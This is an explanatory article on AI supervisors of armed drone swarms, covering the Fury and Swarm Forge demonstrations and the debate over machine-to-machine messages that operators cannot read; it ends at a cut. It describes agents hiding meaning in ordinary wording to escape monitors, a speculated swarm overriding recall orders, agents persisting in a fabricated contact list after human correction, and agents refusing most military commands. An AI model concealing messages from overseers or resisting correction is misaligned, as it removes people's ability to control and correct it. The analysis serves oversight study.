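# AI supervisors of weapons and machine-to-machine messages that operators cannot understand

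## What an AI supervisor of weapons does and how its machines exchange messages

An AI supervisor of weapons is software that turns one commander's order into tasks for several uncrewed vehicles or munitions and adjusts those tasks as events unfold. Such software is called an orchestrator in United States military programmes. The operator is the person who gives it orders and should be able to stop it. Each drone, ground vehicle or munition runs another program, the platform agent, which receives tasks and carries them out.

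These programs send one another messages throughout a mission. The messages can consist of words, fixed codes or bare numbers, and the mission does not depend on anyone reading them. The debate is about what happens if they become unintelligible, meaning that the people responsible cannot understand them in the time they have, whatever the cause. An operator might then not learn that a machine received the wrong task until it attacks the wrong thing. How likely that is depends partly on what the messages look like today, and there is little public evidence about this.

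Work on cooperating robots goes back more than thirty years. In the US Navy's earlier trials, about a dozen autonomous boats made very simple manoeuvres in SWARM, and LOCUST followed a choreographed routine, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). Israel reportedly used a true swarm against Hamas in Gaza in 2021, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). The newer aim is to let a commander brief a mixed group of machines in ordinary language and leave the detailed planning to software. Remote control requires at least one trained person per drone, and the Pentagon wants to escape that requirement, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*.

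### From the order to the detonation

In February 2026, Scout AI, a Californian company founded in 2024 by Colby Adcock and Collin Otis, published a video of such a system at work. In the video, the company's Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator directed one uncrewed ground vehicle and several drones to attack a truck in Central California, and one drone struck the truck with an explosive charge.

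Nearly everything public about the demonstration comes from the company that sells the system. Scout AI (2026) stated that the system ran on real hardware without a script or manual control. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* credits Scout AI as its source, and Flaherty, in *Swarm control*, follows the company's wording closely. TechSpot drew on reporting by Wired, to which Adcock had spoken. Scout AI's release does not give the number of attempts or the failure rate.

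A person first gives Fury an order in ordinary words. TechSpot reports that someone entered a command phrase, while NextGen Defense describes spoken commands. Fury then has to convert the order into commands that machines can execute, a step called intent translation. In New Atlas's examples, an order to move a vehicle forward ten metres leaves the software almost nothing to interpret, but an order to find the red vehicle requires it to work out where to search, which machine to send and whether the object in the camera image is the vehicle the commander meant.

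That latitude makes a new kind of error possible. In an April article on military AI agents, Defense One (2026) quoted researchers who pointed out that an agentic system, which plans its own steps towards a goal, can misinterpret an instruction, whereas a drone following fixed waypoints cannot. The researchers added that current governance frameworks have no mechanism for detecting such a failure. Agents may also reject orders. The same article mentions a paper in which agents derived from the best-known language models rejected about 98 percent of commands from military commanders.

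Fury's supervising model then writes a mission plan and, according to Scout AI, submits it to the commander for approval before executing it. In the company's description, the plan is the only message that requires a person's approval. TechSpot reports that the model has more than 100 billion parameters, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. A model that large needs a powerful computer. Sacra, which profiles private companies for investors, reports that it can run in a secure cloud or on an on-site machine with no outside connection.

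Once the commander approves, Fury sends the tasks to the vehicles. According to TechSpot, each vehicle carries a model of around 10 billion parameters that acts as an agent in its own right. Scout AI says that Fury tasks each vehicle in natural language and also generates instructions in JSON, a text format made of labelled values. The JSON has to match the vehicle's application programming interface (API), the fixed set of commands its software accepts. For example, a task in natural language would be "Drone 2, search the north road", and its JSON equivalent might have separate fields for the vehicle, the type of command and the coordinates of the road.

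A person with enough time could read either form. The release does not make clear which form was sent over which link in California. The vehicles with a language model on board may have received words, while equipment from other makers received JSON. Fury produces the JSON by processing each platform's technical documentation, so engineers don't have to write a translation for every new drone. An error at that stage could produce a message that is legible but wrong, such as an altitude in metres where the drone's software expects feet.

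Vehicles may also direct one another. In TechSpot's version, the off-road vehicle drove to its waypoint, released its drones and directed them towards the truck, so the ground vehicle's agent would have written at least some of the drones' orders. Scout AI's *Multi-Domain Embodied AI*, apparently an early promotional page, advertises coordination between robots through a "natural language protocol". In its sample exchange, a ground vehicle receives an order to fix enemy forces along a route and replies that it is moving out and will arrive in 12 minutes. Soldiers use "fix" to mean pinning an enemy in place. The reply confirms a destination and an arrival time but doesn't show how the vehicle's software interpreted the verb.

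The platform agent sends sub-commands, which are not in words, to the drive system or the flight controller, the component that keeps a drone stable and moves it where it should go. Scout AI did not modify these controllers, so the agent can send only commands that their designers defined in advance. The step inside the agent is less transparent. Fury uses a vision-language-action model, which, as Flaherty explains, takes in video of the robot's surroundings and a text instruction and directly outputs instructions for the robot. Developers make such a model by further training a vision-language model on recorded instructions matched in time with camera images and vehicle data. An observer could therefore read the task given to the model and decode the steering commands it produced, but find no written account of how one led to the other.

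TechSpot reports that seconds after the drones turned towards the truck, one of them received "computational clearance" to detonate its charge on impact, and that the sequence ran without real-time human intervention. This is the most consequential message in the demonstration and the most obscure. The phrase doesn't make clear whether the clearance came from the supervising model, the ground vehicle's agent or a program on the drone itself, or whether it was a sentence, a JSON field or a single number in a control program.

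The vehicles send back video and telemetry, a running stream of measurements such as position and speed. Scout AI described how Fury combines these with command data into one live picture of the mission, reassigns the supporting vehicles when a drone locates the target, and finishes with an assessment of the damage. The operator therefore sees the AI supervisor's summary. If a drone's report was wrong, or if Fury combined it wrongly with others, the operator sees the mistake presented just like a correct report. According to Flaherty, Scout AI's engineers use a tool from another company, Nominal, to review field tests afterwards with video, telemetry and spoken annotations aligned in time. Such a tool helps with development and could help an investigation, but it comes too late for an operator who has seconds to object.

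### The Pentagon's Orchestrator challenge

Fury is one company's attempt to meet a need that the Pentagon had made official a month earlier. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, opened a prize challenge for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. Its partners were the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the successor to an earlier programme for buying drones in bulk. Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes several awards totalling up to $100 million for a software layer that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into actions by vehicles of any make. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the warfare group, said the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why.

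Companies had until 25 January to apply to the contest, and those DIU selected had to be ready to begin the first "sprint" within 10 days of being notified. The tasks get harder with each sprint. Companies that fail a sprint are eliminated, and those that perform well can move straight to contracts for use at scale. The contest was expected to last about six months, according to guidance reported by Breaking Defense.

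Intent translation is much harder for some of the sample orders in the guidance than for others. One order tells the software to place craft 1 to 5 in "echelon left", a diagonal formation. This is mostly geometry, and a person can see at a glance whether the craft have complied. Another tells the vehicles to hold position, save battery and await further tasking unless a threat crosses "Line Bravo". The software has to keep applying that condition over time, and it needs a rule for what counts as a threat, which the order does not supply. Two programs could use different rules for hours and appear to behave identically until something approached the line.

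The Pentagon later gave an update on the programme while the competition was still running. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes live tests in which evaluators judge whether each entry reduces the operator's workload and can integrate a range of uncrewed systems. The department planned to publish results once the competition ended. Until it does, outsiders cannot compare the entries. A low workload score would not by itself show that operators understood the machines' messages to one another, because their workload also falls when the software stops showing them information.

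Other DIU requests give an idea of the traffic such software must handle. According to NextGen Defense, the challenge requires drones to fuse data to coordinate across the whole fleet in real time. An earlier DIU solicitation, covered by ExecutiveGov, sought interfaces for managing hundreds of vehicles, as well as software that combines detections from many sensors into a single target track. Inside Defense reported a request for an "edge world model", a description of the surroundings that a group of uncrewed vehicles creates and shares among its members. Messages in such a system would mostly update a common database with details such as an object's number, position and time of sighting. People designed the database's fields and can look them up. But merging detections into one track discards detail. If two drones classify an object as a truck and a third classifies it as an ambulance,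 the operator may see only one symbol.

### The Swarm Forge test

A second American demonstration used a different arrangement, in which one drone led and three followed. On 8 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, troops launched the four small drones towards a column of inflatable tanks, and the targets blew up at almost the same time. The test was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project for trying out ways of fighting with and against AI. An official told DefenseScoop that it was the first swarm attack with live explosives on American soil.

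The drone software company Auterion supplied the coordinating software, Nemyx. According to Auterion (2026), the operator assigned objectives and authorised lethal effects, while the software handled navigation, formation, the avoidance of conflicts between drones and the final approach. Janes reports that Nemyx runs on a unit that combines the flight controller, a mission computer and the radio link. According to DefenseScoop and the Pentagon's video, the test took place on 8 January. Janes gives 13 January, which is the date of Auterion's announcement.

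Accounts conflict over who picked the targets. A narrator in the Pentagon's video said that the leader drone would identify what needed to be hit and the followers would then attack. Auterion told Breaking Defense that a single human operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Both accounts could be true if the leader only relocated tanks that the operator had already marked, but the most natural reading of the narrator's words is that the leader chose the targets. In that case, the decisive message of the test went from one drone to three others, rather than from a person to a machine as in Auterion's account.

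The company's software lets a person give such an order without using language. During an exercise at the Army's readiness centre for the Pacific, an operator used a function that Auterion calls Pixel Lock to mark each of four light vehicles on the video image. The drones then flew to the vehicles and attacked them, in simulation, without further input. A mark on an image is much harder to misread than a sentence about a red vehicle, but the operator has to find the target first.

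The messages that the leader and followers exchanged in Florida remain unknown. The official DefenseScoop interviewed did not specify whether or how the swarm used AI, and simple position updates in a fixed code would be enough to produce the flight in the video. Auterion claimed that the test took place in a "contested, operationally realistic environment", but DefenseScoop described inflatable tanks on a range and mentioned no enemy interference. Like the Fury video, the test is evidence that the parts can work together once under favourable conditions.

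### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military AI classify these arrangements by how much control a person has over an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine may attack unless a human supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, the machine attacks and no person can stop it. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, after activation, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

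Companies use these terms loosely. Scout AI wrote that Fury keeps a human operator "in the loop for supervision", and the commander in the video approved a plan. But a drone located the truck after that approval, and Fury then redirected the other vehicles by itself. Approving a plan amounts to approving an attack only if the plan identifies the target so exactly that nothing else could fit. Otherwise the commander has approved a description, and the machine determines what matches it. By TechSpot's account of the last few seconds, the demonstration fits "on the loop" at best, and that label applies only if the operator has a working stop command and enough time to use it.

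The Florida test comes closer to having a human in the loop, if Auterion's account is right and the operator both marked the targets and authorised the strikes. United States policy does not require this in every case. As Defense One reads it, the policy subordinates the weapon to human judgement, a weaker condition than a person taking part in each decision.

These labels describe how much control a person has over the attack but don't cover the messages between machines. An operator who approves every strike may still have to rely on the summary on the screen, with no way to check which drone first reported the target, how certain the report was, or what the AI supervisor told the other vehicles to do about it.

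### Five ways a message can be unintelligible

Armed forces encrypt their radio traffic so that an enemy who intercepts it cannot read it. ExecutiveGov's *DIU Issues Commercial Solutions Opening for UxV Networking Tools* lists encryption, authentication and intrusion detection among the protections that DIU wants for drone networks. The receiving machine holds a key that recovers the original message, and the operator's own side can hold the same key. Operators with the key can decrypt the message, but they may still not understand it.

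A single invented order serves to show the differences: "Drone 2, search the north road and do not cross the river."

**Encoded but decodable.** The order might travel as four numbers, standing for the vehicle, the task, the area and the boundary. An operator who saw "2, 7, 14, 3" would not understand it, but anyone with the code table could restore the sentence, and a program could do so instantly. Encoding is useful because the English sentence takes up 58 bytes in plain text, while the four numbers can take up four. In its networking request, DIU expects the drones to operate on low-bandwidth links, where that saving matters. Displaying the translation lets operators read the order, as long as the table is complete and the software on every vehicle uses the same version.

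Messages may be too fast or too numerous for an operator to follow, even if every one is in flawless English. If 100 drones each send one message a second, they produce 6,000 a minute. A person who can read one every two seconds reads 30 a minute, or half of one percent of the total. Filters and summaries can reduce the load, but the operator must then trust the program that selects the messages. An investigator with a week to spend on the same log might understand all of it, but by then the operator's chance to stop the strike would have passed.

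Programs that train together may gradually change how they use words, because training rewards the outcome of the mission rather than the clarity of the messages. This is called language drift. Two agents might come to use "search" to mean "circle at a distance" because they have found that this works well. The words on the screen would look normal at first and mislead anyone who gave them their usual meaning. Later, the grammar might break down too. Programs may also develop a learned code, a signalling system that emerges in training because it earns reward and that sometimes uses arbitrary symbols. Nobody has written a code table for it, so people have to infer the meanings from what the machines do after each signal.

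**Latent messages consist of a model's internal numbers.** A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, reworks them through many layers of calculation and turns the result back into words. To send a latent message, a model skips the last step and passes its numbers directly to another model. The four-number order above looks similar on a screen, but an engineer assigned a meaning to each of its numbers, whereas the meaning of a latent message is spread across thousands of values shaped by training. The size of latent messages offers some protection against their use over radio links. A list of 4,096 values at two bytes each occupies 8,192 bytes before compression, about 140 times as much as the English sentence. Fury's supervisor and its platform agents differ so much in size that they would normally also need a trained converter between them, because the lists inside one would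 not fit the other.

A message can read as plain English and also carry a hidden meaning for a receiver that recognizes a pattern in it. If a sender can write either "search" or "scan", the choice can carry one bit of information. Ten such choices in a conversation can distinguish 1,024 signals (2 to the power of 10). Two programs can learn to do this without instruction from a human designer if training happens to reward it.

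Scout AI's published material describes messages in words and JSON, which are open to the first two problems. Language drift, latent messages and hidden meanings are known from work on AI models, but neither Scout AI's release nor Auterion's account of the Florida test mentions them. Some of the five problems are easier to notice than others. An operator can see that strings of numbers are unreadable, and can usually tell when messages are arriving too fast to follow. Early drift and hidden meanings give no such warning, because the person reading the log believes they have understood it. The way to catch them is to compare what the receiving machine did with the instructions as written.

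## The warning that armed machines will coordinate in terms no commander can follow

Some critics of military AI fear that commanders could lose control of a group of weapons without noticing, because the decisions that matter would pass between machines in a form that nobody reads. The full argument combines claims from several writers, none of whom makes all of it. Its premises are:

1. Weapons will exchange messages during an attack with no person between them.
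2. Efficiency will favour messages that people cannot read.
3. The group will adopt tactics that no one ordered.
4. People will learn of those tactics only from their effects, too late to stop them.

Software could produce this outcome without being hostile or conscious, even if it pursued only its assigned mission. Unreadable messages and tactics that nobody ordered also make each other worse. Operators who could read the messages might notice a new tactic while it was forming, and they would have less need to read them if their weapons always kept to the ordered tactics.

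### Klare's swarm and the Commission's warning

Michael Klare, an emeritus professor of peace and world security studies, makes the claims about communication and tactics most vividly in his essay *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?* He apparently wrote it in early 2024, about two years before Scout AI published its video. Diplomats and officials were then arguing over whether weapons should be able to kill without human oversight. Opponents said such weapons could not tell civilians from combatants, and American officials replied that engineers could design them to comply with the law. Klare complained that neither side had considered what would happen once the weapons could communicate with one another and work out unscripted tactics.

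Klare contrasts two designs. In the first, which most American programmes followed at the time, uncrewed weapons were paired with crewed ones, such as a "loyal wingman" drone that would accompany an F-35 fighter, and human commanders stayed in charge of the mission. In the second, a swarm of equals, scores or hundreds of machines would share data and change tactics together. He takes this idea from Paul Scharre, who in a 2014 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, imagined weapons that would "vote" on how to attack. The recent demonstrations fit neither design exactly. Fury's vehicles take tasks from a supervising model and the Florida drones followed a leader, so neither group was a swarm of equals, but no pilot flew alongside them either.

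In Klare's example, a swarm receives an order to destroy every enemy radar and anti-aircraft battery within certain coordinates, with no instructions on how to do it. Its members communicate with one another and choose their manoeuvres as they move. This could lead to emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that arises from the members' interaction and that nobody programmed into any of them. Such behaviour might win the battle, but it might also destroy civilian infrastructure, or a communications site that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, without any commander intending it.

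Up to this point, Klare has assumed only a loosely worded objective and software free to choose the means. He then goes much further. Designers would presumably order the weapons to return to base if they lost contact with their supervisors, but he wonders whether the "group-mind" could override that order, fight on past its limits or turn on its own side. He does not explain how this would happen. He also mentions "limited test data" that point to unconventional tactics, but does not identify the tests.

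Klare draws support from the US National Security Commission on AI, led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. In its 2021 final report, the Commission urged the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. But it also warned, in a passage Klare quotes, that unchecked global use of autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation, partly because of "challenging and untested complexities of interaction" between them.

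The Commission's warning is more credible because it came from people who wanted these weapons. But it is broader than Klare's claim and does not mention unreadable messages. Two opposing weapons can interact by reacting to each other's movements without exchanging messages, and the reference to global use suggests that the Commission had such encounters at least partly in mind. Klare added the words "emergent behaviors" to the quotation himself, in brackets. The word "untested" also describes a gap in knowledge rather than an observed failure.

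### How efficiency could make messages unreadable

The claim about unreadable messages comes from research on civilian AI. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines an imagined electricity grid in which AI agents manage household appliances, batteries and the national network. Each agent has data on only part of the grid, and the agents are far apart and must limit how much they communicate. Drones on a weak radio link face similar constraints. Agents that train together under such conditions can develop an efficient code that people cannot understand.

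Darius and colleagues then describe how this could cause a blackout. Engineers cannot diagnose faults in a code they do not understand. Security software normally looks for departures from ordinary traffic, but a code that keeps changing has no stable pattern to compare against. An attacker who worked out its rules could insert false signals without the operators recognising them. The code may also work only in the conditions in which the agents learned it, so that a small disturbance breaks their coordination and the failure spreads. They call this risk "uncontrollable communication". A military equivalent would be a group of drones whose code worked well on the training range but failed under a new kind of jamming.

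One of their examples gives the premise only limited support. They cite a method that reduced how often grid agents communicated by up to 30 to 40 percent while keeping voltage at least as stable as before. The agents sent messages only when they needed to, but infrequent messages can still be readable. Efficiency favours short messages, but engineers can write a short code themselves and keep the table that decodes it, as with the four-number order to search the north road. The premise therefore also depends on developers letting training design the code because the result performs better than anything they could write.

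*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at the Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, covers agents built on language models. It uses the term "legibility collapse" for language drift so severe that people need special tools to interpret the messages, and it distinguishes two causes. In benign drift, agents settle on a shorthand because it is quicker, or because it happened to work once and became a habit. In coordinated deception, agents hide the meaning of their messages because escaping oversight helps them reach their goals. The framework uses words such as "planning" and "colluding" to describe patterns of behaviour, without attributing human-like intent to the software.

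The drift can have serious effects even when its cause is benign. An investigator who cannot read a log is no better off if the agents had no incentive to hide anything. But the cause affects what people can do about it. A translator has a reasonable chance of decoding shorthand because the agents are not working against the translation, whereas agents that conceal a meaning inside ordinary sentences use the readable text to disguise it.

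Monitoring can even encourage concealment. Suppose developers reward drone agents in training for completed strikes, and a monitor aborts a strike whenever it finds a suspicious message. The agents could get more reward by avoiding the suspicious behaviour, or by continuing it in words the monitor does not recognise. Reid and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep such monitors' scores out of the training reward.

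The framework places legibility collapse mainly in open environments, where agents with unrelated owners interact and nobody has the authority to require readable messages. An armed force that owns every machine in its fleet has that authority and can reject software that drifts away from readable messages. Such a force would still face two other problems that the framework describes. Planning can be spread across so many agents that every log is readable but none contains the whole chain of reasoning. Agents from different organisations may also use a field such as "authorised" in different senses. This second problem could easily affect the Pentagon's orchestrators, which have to direct vehicles of any make.

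### Surprising tactics do not need unreadable messages

Klare worries that weapons will communicate with each other without human involvement and choose their own tactics, but he does not say that their messages will be unreadable. A swarm that exchanged messages in plain English could still choose tactics its commander did not expect.

Something similar happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which language-model agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues report that four agents were organising an event in mid-2025 when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. The others took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no such list. Nobody had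 programmed the agents to do this, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone had trouble reading their messages.

Programs can also coordinate without sending messages. The same paper cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. After stations adopted pricing software, profit margins rose by roughly 36 percent in markets with two or three competitors. The programs had no way to communicate, but they could adapt to one another's prices. Drones that track one another's movements might coordinate in a similar way, and an inspector would find no record of it in the message log.

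Forbidding communication would not prevent emergent behaviour and could make it worse. Darius and colleagues describe an experiment by Altmann and colleagues in which two agents had to collect items in a simulated grid but could not communicate. The agents chased each other instead of splitting up to cover more ground. Nobody had asked for this behaviour, and a simple message might have prevented it.

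The reverse can also happen. Drones could exchange positions in a learned code that nobody understands and still fly exactly the formation the commander ordered.

The problems are separate, so a remedy for one may not help with the other. Requiring machines to write to one another in plain language would make their messages easier to understand but would not prevent Klare's swarm from choosing a bad tactic. A hard limit on where the group may fly and what it may attack would restrict its tactics even if its messages remained unreadable. Testing each drone on its own would not be enough. Darius and colleagues cite Rushby, who found that safe components can form an unsafe system by interacting in a way nobody anticipated or by behaving unexpectedly along a link the designers knew about. An operator who reads every message is watching only the known links and could miss the unanticipated interactions.

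### What people have observed and what they predict

Neither framework contains evidence from combat. Darius and colleagues built their scenarios around electricity grids and welfare offices, and assumed that agents would be used there on a larger scale than they are now. Reid and colleagues cover only language-model agents in which at least one organisation has a stake, and do not claim that their conclusions extend to other kinds of AI. Both frameworks offer reasons to look for certain failures in weapons, but no estimate of how often those failures would occur.

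Part of the warning describes something that has already happened, since weapons have exchanged messages without a person between them, at least in the California and Florida demonstrations.

The claim that such messages will become unreadable is a forecast, supported by laboratory experiments on learned codes and by signs of similar pressure in language models. Reid and colleagues cite the published safety documentation for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which discusses a tendency towards illegible reasoning after training for performance. But that reasoning is text a model produces while it works on a problem, and a model could reason illegibly and still send clear instructions to a drone.

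Emergent group behaviour is well documented in civilian software, as the petrol prices and the invented list show. In armed groups it is only predicted, and its danger would depend on how much freedom the weapons have. Drones that can attack only the four vehicles an operator has marked could invent few new tactics, mostly for reaching the vehicles. A group with orders to destroy every radar in a region could invent far more. Klare's rebellious swarm is even more speculative. Darius and colleagues noted in December 2025 that no existing software agents set their own goals without an overall goal from their developers. This is evidence against weapons deciding to change sides, but they could still pursue an ordered goal in a disastrous way.

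People might learn of a tactic only from its effects, depending on how fast the attack is and what the operator's screen shows. Even afterwards, the cause may be hard to find. Reid and colleagues describe cases in which many individually reasonable actions together cause harm, so an investigator with a complete and readable log would still find no decisive step. In the AI Village, by contrast, people noticed the mistake as it happened, but telling the agents about it did not stop them. The search ended only when a person stepped in.

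## The case for AI supervisors and for judging them by tested behaviour

The officials and companies building AI supervisors begin their case with a shortage of pilots. Remote control takes at least one trained pilot per drone, so 500 drones in the air need 500 pilots, and more if they fly through several shifts. An armed force can buy cheap drones much faster than it can train people to fly them. If software let one operator direct 50 drones, ten operators could direct all 500.

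The war in Ukraine has strengthened the case for large numbers of drones. Drones account for about 70 percent of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Ukraine had too few tanks and aircraft and turned to cheap drones instead. But the article describes strikes that people carried out remotely, so the figure supports buying many drones and only indirectly supports letting software control them.

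Jamming gives armed forces another reason to want autonomy. A remotely piloted drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. An enemy who fills those frequencies with noise can break the connection, and the drone may then drift, land or crash. A drone that can recognise its target by itself can finish the attack without a link. This is a better argument for software on each drone than for an AI supervisor, which also has to send its tasks by radio. Jamming that cuts off a pilot can also cut off the supervisor and the operator's command to stop. Nearby vehicles might still be able to coordinate by relaying messages to one another, but the operator would not hear them.

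Officials also argue that plain-language orders would return command to officers. When the Defense Innovation Unit announced its Orchestrator challenge in January 2026, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan said he wanted people to command machines the way they already give orders, by stating the effects they want, the constraints, the timing and the priorities, rather than by clicking through menus or programming each behaviour. On this view, an AI supervisor gives an officer's judgement more direct influence over the weapons, because the officer no longer needs a technician to translate.

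Donovan's condition was that the human, whom he called the ethical decision maker, must always understand what the system is doing and why. This would be difficult to meet, because a map can show what the vehicles are doing, but the reasons are harder to display. A drone might turn back because its battery is low, or because another drone has reported that the road is clear. In the second case, the reason is in a message between machines, so the operator needs either the message or an accurate summary of it.

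Taken literally, Donovan's condition would rule out messages that nobody can understand in time. But he then said he wanted to strike at greater speed and tempo to overwhelm adversaries, and greater speed leaves operators less time to understand the messages. The announcement sets no standard of understanding that a company would have to meet, so the condition is a stated aim rather than a test.

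### The Autonomous Warfare Command and its critics

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to build such systems and provide them across the armed forces. A four-star officer would lead it, and it would join the 11 existing combatant commands, the headquarters responsible for particular regions or tasks. The plan had grown since April, when Hegseth told a House committee to expect a "sub-unified command", according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*.

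Hegseth compared expensive precision weapons to bolts of lightning and masses of cheap drones to steady wind and rain, and said the United States needed both. Weeks (2026), in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*, reports that the Pentagon intends to establish the Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, but that Congress has to approve it first. Each service will also set up its own component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

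Senators had already proposed something similar. Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?* describes a provision in the Senate's draft defence bill for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, said the command would standardise how all the services use uncrewed systems in combat. Standardisation could greatly affect machine-to-machine messages, because a single large buyer could insist on readable messages or spread whatever code performs best through the whole force.

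Critics answered that the command would weaken oversight. Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, published by The Intercept on 8 October, argues that its purchasing powers are meant to thwart effective scrutiny. Gabe Murphy, an analyst at the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, told Turse that the purpose was to deploy untested weapons and so cut out the oversight that autonomous systems need. An anonymous former Pentagon official predicted a financial fiasco. Most of these objections concern money and procurement rather than whether operators can understand a drone's messages, but they also bear on who checks the weapons before operators have to rely on them.

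Turse reports that Hegseth suggested testing weapons on battlefields whenever feasible. In a later statement, the Pentagon said it would use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to abandon (Report, *US keen to establish Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027*, 2026). Murphy's word "untested" may therefore be too strong. But Report's account mentions no rule that a system must pass an exercise before troops take it into combat.

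Other critics worry more about civilians. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Common Dreams in April that focusing only on maximum lethality was incompatible with protecting them. She called for guardrails to ensure that forces distinguish civilians from combatants and weigh expected harm against military gain.

Military leaders often reply that people will still make the decisions. During the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Middle East, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. The journalist Klippenstein responds in *Death by A.I*, a newsletter article, that the speed and scale of operations turn such decisions into a rubber stamp. Even if Cooper is right, the person deciding would still depend on the software's summary.

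### Predictable effects instead of readable messages

Another defence of AI supervisors is that commanders need weapons with predictable effects, and the messages producing those effects can be unreadable as long as the results are reliable. On this view, operators do not need to know why each machine acts. Commanders already depend on equipment of this kind. Aircraft and ships in NATO forces share the positions of friendly and enemy forces over Link 16, a data link whose raw traffic means nothing to the crews, who see symbols on a display. An officer who launches a guided missile does not read the calculations that steer it either.

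Link 16 is only a partial precedent for learned codes, because engineers wrote its message formats and can look up what every field means. A learned code would have no such documentation. Link 16 shows that operators can work safely without reading raw messages, but someone may still need to be able to read them.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats predictability and understandability as separate qualities. Put simply, an AI system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if people can tell why it does so. Holland Michel asks how much of each a weapon needs in a given use, so the answer can differ between missions.

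A system can behave predictably without its messages being understandable, and the reverse is also possible. Drones using a code that nobody understands can still fly the ordered formation, while a commander can be surprised by what drones do even when their messages are in plain English.

Even a very reliable machine can be unpredictable in one sense. In the same study, Holland Michel imagines a drone mapping a network of tunnels. Its operators may know exactly how it responds to a wall or a junction, but they can't predict what it will do because they don't know where the walls and junctions are. He calls this operational unpredictability and attributes it to all autonomous systems, which people use because they can handle situations their operators cannot anticipate.

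In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), Nathan Gabriel Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels. He thinks a better question is whether people can predict what a system will do in a given situation. They can for many older autonomous weapons, such as anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, and the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles, which pick out threats mainly by speed and heading. In Wood's view, a user who knows when such a weapon works and when it doesn't knows enough to use it responsibly, even if they can't explain each shot.

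For a drone in a group, though, the situation includes the messages it receives. An operator who wants to know what it will do on meeting a truck also needs to know whether another drone has just sent it a message that trucks are hostile. If nobody can read that message, the operator has to treat the whole group as a single machine, with the order and the surroundings as inputs and the attacks as outputs. This is possible, but it requires testing far more situations.

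### Wood's doubts about explanations

Wood argues mainly against the demand for explainable AI, which gives people reasons for its outputs. The US Defense Department and the International Committee of the Red Cross both include explainability among the factors that matter for responsible military AI. Wood agrees that explanations help the engineers who design a weapon and the troubleshooters who repair it after a mistake, but he doubts that they help the people using it in a fight.

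His argument is simplest for weapons that operate with no human supervision, because nobody is there to read an explanation during the attack. An explanation written beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and lighting condition the weapon might meet, so it would be either too long to use or too incomplete to trust.

Explanations can also fail when somebody is watching the system. A short explanation may leave out the factor that caused the error, and a soldier in combat lacks the time and technical training to follow a full one. Wood cites Cynthia Rudin's example of an image-recognition system that produced heat maps of a dog photograph, marking the areas that counted as evidence for a given label. The map for "Siberian husky" looked sensible, but the map for "transverse flute" looked almost the same. A person who saw only the husky map could easily have concluded that the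 system's reasoning was sound.

Wood also worries that explanations could make armed forces careless. They might treat explainability as a formality, or assume that a soldier trained on one system could safely supervise another because both provide explanations. He would prefer people to train with a particular system until they know how it behaves, as a handler does with a combat dog. Wood cannot read his own dog's mind, but he can tell six kinds of sniffing apart and recognise the one that means the dog has found food, better than a stranger could with a written guide.

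Wood's military example is Iran Air Flight 655, which the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot down, killing 290 people. He attributes the shootdown to failures in teamwork between people and machines and between combat units, and argues that a more explainable Aegis combat system would not have addressed the cause.

Wood accepts opaque AI pilots for dogfights partly because he thinks targeting mistakes are much less likely in combat between jet fighters. That may be true once two fighters have identified each other, but the Vincennes crew made their mistake earlier, when they were identifying the airliner.

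Wood's objections concern explanations that a system gives to people, and not all of them apply to messages between machines. A heat map can be misleading without affecting what the system does. But a machine that receives a message acts partly on it, so an accurate record of the message is evidence about the cause of the attack, even if the machine interpreted it in an unexpected way.

Wood's alternative would be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's plans. He wants individual systems, or possibly small groups of linked ones, to have dedicated handlers who train with them from the start, whereas the Pentagon wants one person to direct many vehicles of any make. That person could know the supervising software well but know little about a drone that joined the group that morning. Wood also excludes weapons that keep learning during a mission, and assumes that developers act in good faith and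 design weapons to hold back when a target is doubtful. His case for relying on predictability is weaker without those conditions.

### What tests can and cannot certify

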